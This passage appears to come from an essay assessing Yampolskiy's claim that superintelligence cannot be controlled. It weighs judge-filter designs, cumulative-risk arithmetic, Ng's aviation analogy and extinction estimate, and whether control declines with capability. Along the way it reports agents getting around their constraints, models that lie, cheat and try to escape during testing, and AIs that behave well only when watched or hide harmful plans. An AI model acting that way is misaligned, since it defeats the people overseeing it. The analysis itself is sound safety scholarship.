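
Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof based on "Disobey!" would also apply to human beings, and even to a person's control over themselves. If human thinking is a kind of computation, Rice's theorem applies to it as well. Yet many people could easily hurt those around them and reliably choose not to, so undecidability does not prevent a mind from being trustworthy. But people are not superintelligent, they depend on one another, and some of those who gained great power have used it terribly. The human example therefore does not show that a superintelligence could be trustworthy.

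A stranger suggestion is an enormous lookup table. If a group of wise human advisers could bring about some good outcome by answering messages, a machine that gave the same answers would bring it about too. If the messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so a table could list the advisers' answer to each one, and the machine could read its answers from the table.

Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody could build it. For messages of 1,000 bits it would need about 10^301 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A much smaller program might give the same answers, but the argument includes no method for finding or recognising one. One reader objected that the table might not count as a superintelligence, since it only does what a group of people could do. Another pointed out that a superintelligence is usually supposed to improve itself,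 which a fixed table cannot do. Yampolskiy could make the same reply, since he chose self-improving machines as his case.

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI for alignment, but propose building AIs only from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. Even a small set of parts yields an unlimited number of safe AIs.

Their simplest example is a filter. Let J(i, o) be a "judge", a program that returns true if output o is acceptable in response to input i. If the judge rejects the AI's output, the system instead gives a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output of the system is then acceptable by the judge's standard, however badly the AI behaves. The method requires a guarantee that the AI and the judge will always finish running, but it doesn't require any understanding of the AI.

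That guarantee is easy to give for a single pass through an ordinary neural network, which involves a fixed amount of calculation. It is harder to give for agents, which run a model in a loop and may never stop. The judge also examines one output at a time, so it could approve a series of steps that together cause harm.

Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the AI the objective U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. An AI that pursued this objective would eventually prefer to stop. But this assumes that the AI pursues the objective its designers wrote down, which is one of the main things in doubt. The counter does not need that assumption, though Yampolskiy would expect a superintelligence to find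 a way around the counter.

An AI that always stops is not necessarily safe either. Melo and colleagues say that stopping only makes alignment decidable, and checking it could still take far too long, because an AI that accepts inputs of L bits has 2^L possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written the judge, a program that can assess any output against human values, and they say that writing it would be the main difficulty in practice. A judge that approved only the default output would make the system safe but useless. For a superintelligence to be useful, the judge would have to assess plans that people may not understand. If it mistakenly approved a harmful plan, the system would carry out that plan even though the proof still held.

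## Does safety require a guarantee?

Some people respond to Yampolskiy's limited claim by agreeing with it. He told Nate Hagens on Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that they say "There is no safe software" and ask why he is talking about it. Others expect AI to help make AI safe when the time comes. Yampolskiy concluded that there is no real counterargument so far, but the first reply is the beginning of one, because people rely every day on software that nobody can guarantee. The lack of a guarantee therefore can't be enough to make a technology unacceptable.

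### The comparison with aircraft

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, made a similar point about aircraft on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast in August 2026. According to InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Ng said that nobody can control AI perfectly because its outputs are partly random, just as nobody can control an aircraft perfectly because of the wind. Early aircraft crashed and killed people, and engineers learned from the crashes until flying became much safer. Ng thinks engineers usually develop complex systems this way, adding capability carefully while they improve the controls. He accepted that AI failures had already done some harm, but did not think they made a loss of control inevitable.

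Ng was answering a general fear that AI will escape human control, and InternetUA gives no sign that he had Yampolskiy in mind. The two agree about randomness. Yampolskiy writes that "non-deterministic systems can't be shown to always be 100% safe". He also expects society to reject machines that make mistakes, even if they make fewer than people do, but people board aircraft knowing that some crash.

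The comparison with aviation is a good argument against the idea that anything without a guarantee is unacceptable, but a weaker reason to expect AI to become as safe as flying. Aviation improved because crashes were obvious and plenty of people were alive to investigate them. Yampolskiy doubts that either would be true of a superintelligence's failures. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that thousands of agents had worked together for four months to get around their constraints, and that he worried about what else AI systems had done unnoticed.

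Engineers can examine an aircraft before anyone flies because it is fairly harmless on the ground, but a sufficiently capable AI might already be dangerous during testing. Yampolskiy also argues that testers can list the mistakes to look for in a tool that schedules flights, but not in a system that invents new physics.

Yampolskiy's best answer may be his comparison with people. We have never managed to make a safe human, he said, despite morals, ethics and lie detectors, and an employee may always steal data. We can live with this because people are roughly equal in power and intelligence, so a group can restrain one person. Something a million times smarter would end that equality. This explains why imperfect safety has been good enough until now and why it might stop being so, but the explanation depends mostly on the size of the gap between us and the machine, and little on the lack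 of a guarantee.

### One failure may be final

In the preprint, Yampolskiy answers the objection by saying that for existential risks there is "no such thing as partial safety". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted extinction, which allows no second attempt, with ordinary computer security, where someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and credit card and moves on.

Humanity cannot go partly extinct, but the probability of extinction can be higher or lower. Neither a one in two chance of extinction nor a one in a million chance guarantees safety, yet everybody would prefer the second. If any chance of extinction were unacceptable, a world without AI would also be unacceptable, because asteroids and pandemics could cause extinction too.

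In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Ng argues that AI could help with pandemics and climate change, and that an honest account of its risks should include the risks it reduces. Yampolskiy would get those benefits from narrow systems built for particular problems, such as curing a specific disease. If such systems can provide nearly all of the benefits, general superintelligence adds risk for little gain, and even a small risk is hard to justify. This is a reasonable argument against building superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on control being impossible.

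Yampolskiy's own concessions assume that a system can be partly safe. He grants that a compromise system could carry limited risk and that effort makes AI safer. He also quotes an earlier book of his: "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system".

These remarks are consistent if Yampolskiy means that safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe in any one year, but that catastrophe still comes eventually. When Hagens suggested that "safer" was like being half pregnant, Yampolskiy answered that it "buys you time".

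### Adding up the risk

Whether it must come in the end depends on how the yearly risks add up. Let p_t be the chance of a catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through n years is then

(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

The cumulative failure probability, which is the chance of at least one catastrophic failure over the whole period, is 1 minus this product.

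Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% every year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and it approaches zero over longer periods. If the annual risk p stays constant, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/p years, which here is 1,000. Cutting the risk to 0.01% would raise the average wait to 10,000 years, which is what Yampolskiy means by buying time.

Now suppose the risk is 1% in the first year but halves every year after that. The yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. The cumulative probability of catastrophe can't exceed this sum, so humanity has about a 98% chance of never suffering one, even though the first year is ten times as dangerous as in the other example.

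Even if the risk of catastrophe falls every year, it may not fall fast enough to prevent one. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually, though it may take an extremely long time.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 years | Chance of no catastrophe ever |
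|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | About 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | About 93% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every year | About 98% | About 98% |

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real risks. But they show that failure isn't certain just because one failure may be final and safety has to last forever. Yampolskiy must also assume that the risk falls too slowly or not at all.

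Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of what an impossibility proof could show. It could show that an AI cannot have a "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification", which measures risk over rounds instead of years. Or it could show that the AI's goals cannot stay reliably attached to what its programmers intended while its picture of the world changes.

The simplest such proof would show that every round must carry at least some fixed risk, however small. Over enough rounds, failure would then be certain. Yampolskiy never proves that this minimum risk exists. He more or less assumes it in his thesis that every security system eventually fails, which he defends by saying, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer". He also predicts that "every future safety mechanism will fall short and eventually fail in some way". This prediction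 is hard to refute because it has no deadline, so any mechanism that still works can be counted as one that has not failed yet.

### Perpetual motion

Yampolskiy described a "perpetual safety machine" to Fridman. He told The Great Simplification that such a machine would have to never make a mistake, no matter how much the AI improved itself or whom it dealt with, and even if somebody hacked it.

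Yampolskiy's analogy with perpetual motion assumes what he needs to prove. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, which apply to every possible design. Nobody has found a similar law that sets a minimum failure rate for minds. Physics also allows a machine to run for a very long time if it gets energy from outside, as a clock does when somebody keeps winding it. People might similarly keep an AI safe by continually monitoring and repairing it.

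Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy on his podcast whether defenders could anticipate attacks, as they do in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy said they could "keep up for a while", but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence would grow too large and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. That is a serious problem if people have to do all the monitoring themselves.

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute, described proposals in which each AI helps to align a slightly more capable successor. Yampolskiy called this "a great proposal" but thought that more steps and more agents would create more chances for error. He is right if each step is about as risky as the one before. But a more capable AI might be better at checking its successor, so the risk per step could fall quickly. Or the difficulty of checking each successor might grow faster than the ability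 to check it. Much of the dispute about control depends on which would happen, and there is very little evidence either way.

Löb's theorem, which appears in another passage Yampolskiy quotes, may limit such a chain. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasoned within such a system might therefore be unable to prove that a successor using the same system was safe. This would rule out one kind of guarantee but would not set a minimum for the chance that the successor goes wrong. Similarly, mathematicians cannot prove from within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, but hardly any expect to find a contradiction in it.

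### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI can be controlled. Ng puts it on those who warn that AI could cause human extinction. He writes that most of their arguments come down to "it could happen", and that he can't prove AI won't kill everyone any more than he can prove that our radio signals won't bring hostile aliens.

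Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different claims. Anyone who says that control is impossible has to support that claim, and the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't support it. Anyone who wants to build a superintelligence has to give good reason to think it is safe enough. Similarly, regulators should not approve a drug if its maker cannot show that it is reasonably safe, but that failure doesn't prove the drug is poisonous.

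Yampolskiy holds that nobody could prove a system safe even if somebody built a safe one. If he is right, developers would fail to produce the proof he demands whether or not control was possible, so their failure is not evidence either way.

A weaker demand than a guarantee would be more useful. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he knows of no paper, patent or prototype for controlling a superintelligence, only guardrails that block certain words and topics. The preprint ends by quoting a writer who thinks that, without a tight proof, the realistic course may be to make good behaviour probable through extensive simulations and other measures. Developers could pass or fail such a test. In the preprint, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also takes the danger seriously, applies a similar standard, calling it feasible but not easy to solve safety "well enough to move forward".

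Christiano thinks the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that control is impossible. If someone starts at 50% on whether control is impossible, and thinks a solvable problem this hard would have an 80% chance of still being unsolved by now, the failure so far should raise their estimate only to about 56%. Christiano adds that even if the clean mathematical versions of the problem turned out to be impossible, the messy real one might consist of a long list of fairly easy tasks. He also thinks a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help people agree not to build dangerous systems.

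Yampolskiy wants that agreement now, and he told Hagens that the ban must be permanent, not just a pause. A pause until developers can show adequate safety makes sense if the control problem is unsolved but may be solvable. A permanent ban needs a further reason, such as that control is impossible, or the claim that narrow systems would give us nearly everything we want.

Ng prefers estimates to proofs, and in his Senate statement he estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction over the next century. He gives less than a 0.1% chance that a leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% that other leading AIs fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than 1% that the first AI gains the means to do it. Multiplying the three gives a chance of less than one in ten million.

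The multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI capable of forming and hiding such a plan would probably be unusually good at evading other systems and acquiring weapons. If the last two steps each had a 50% chance, the total would be one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times Ng's figure. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and admits that some of its assumptions are debatable, but he believes the risk is "vanishingly small". His view has changed little since then, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that in September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science".

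### Alarm without impossibility

Many people who reject Yampolskiy's strong claim are much closer to his view of the danger than to Ng's. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone, but says that none of them is about anything being impossible in principle. In an earlier remark that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky said he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if we had 200 years and no penalty for failing. He is alarmed because he thinks we have less time than that and can't fail without penalty.

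Christiano, who doubted the evidence for impossibility, has also warned publicly of a substantial risk that AI will take over. He can consistently believe both this and that the problem is solvable, just as an engineer can believe that safe bridges are possible and refuse to cross a particular one.

Yampolskiy also makes a probabilistic argument. Designers need not deal with arbitrary programs, which is the standard reply to Rice's theorem, and he answers that few of them focus on safety. He puts the share at about 1% of AI researchers, since a big AI conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance that the first AGI had been designed for safety from the start would be at most 9%.

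The calculation is very rough. It treats the first AGI as a random draw from the whole field, although a few large companies are far more likely to build it. An AI designed for safety might also turn out to be unsafe, in which case the risk would be higher than he estimates. But the argument is about neglect of safety, which people can correct by working harder on it, whereas a proof that control is impossible would be a reason to stop building AGI.

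### Does control fall as capability rises?

Yampolskiy draws the trade-off between control and autonomy as two curves. As an AI becomes more capable, its autonomy rises and people's control over it falls. His compromise between capability and control lies at some intermediate point on the curves. He gives no measurements for them in the preprint. He also treats greater autonomy as "synonymous with decreased safety", so part of the result is true by definition.

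In interviews, Yampolskiy cites the failures of existing models. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested that people had probably got every large language model to do something its developers didn't intend. He told The Great Simplification that whenever testers try to make a model misbehave, they report that it lies, cheats and tries to escape, and that companies release the models anyway. Even if he is right about every model, these failures show only that control is imperfect. To show that control weakens as models become more capable, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, considering both how often they fail and how much harm the failures do.

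Greater capability can also make a machine easier to direct. In Yampolskiy's own example, a car that pulls over onto the shoulder is safer than one that stops in the middle of the highway, but it needs more common sense. Ng similarly argues that advanced systems are already smart enough to know that people want them, by default, to obey the law and do no harm. But a system can know what people want without wanting it too, and a more capable system would be better at hiding that. Control might therefore increase with capability for a while and then decrease.

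The behaviour of today's models cannot establish what would happen with a superintelligence. For now, people can usually inspect a model's work, retrain the model or switch it off. A system that understood its testers better than they understood it might behave well only while they were watching. But the failures of today's methods do not show that better ones are impossible. Reed (2026) summarises an interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, who thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving says that AI companies' plans for alignment might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would keep working as AI advanced from human level to superintelligence.
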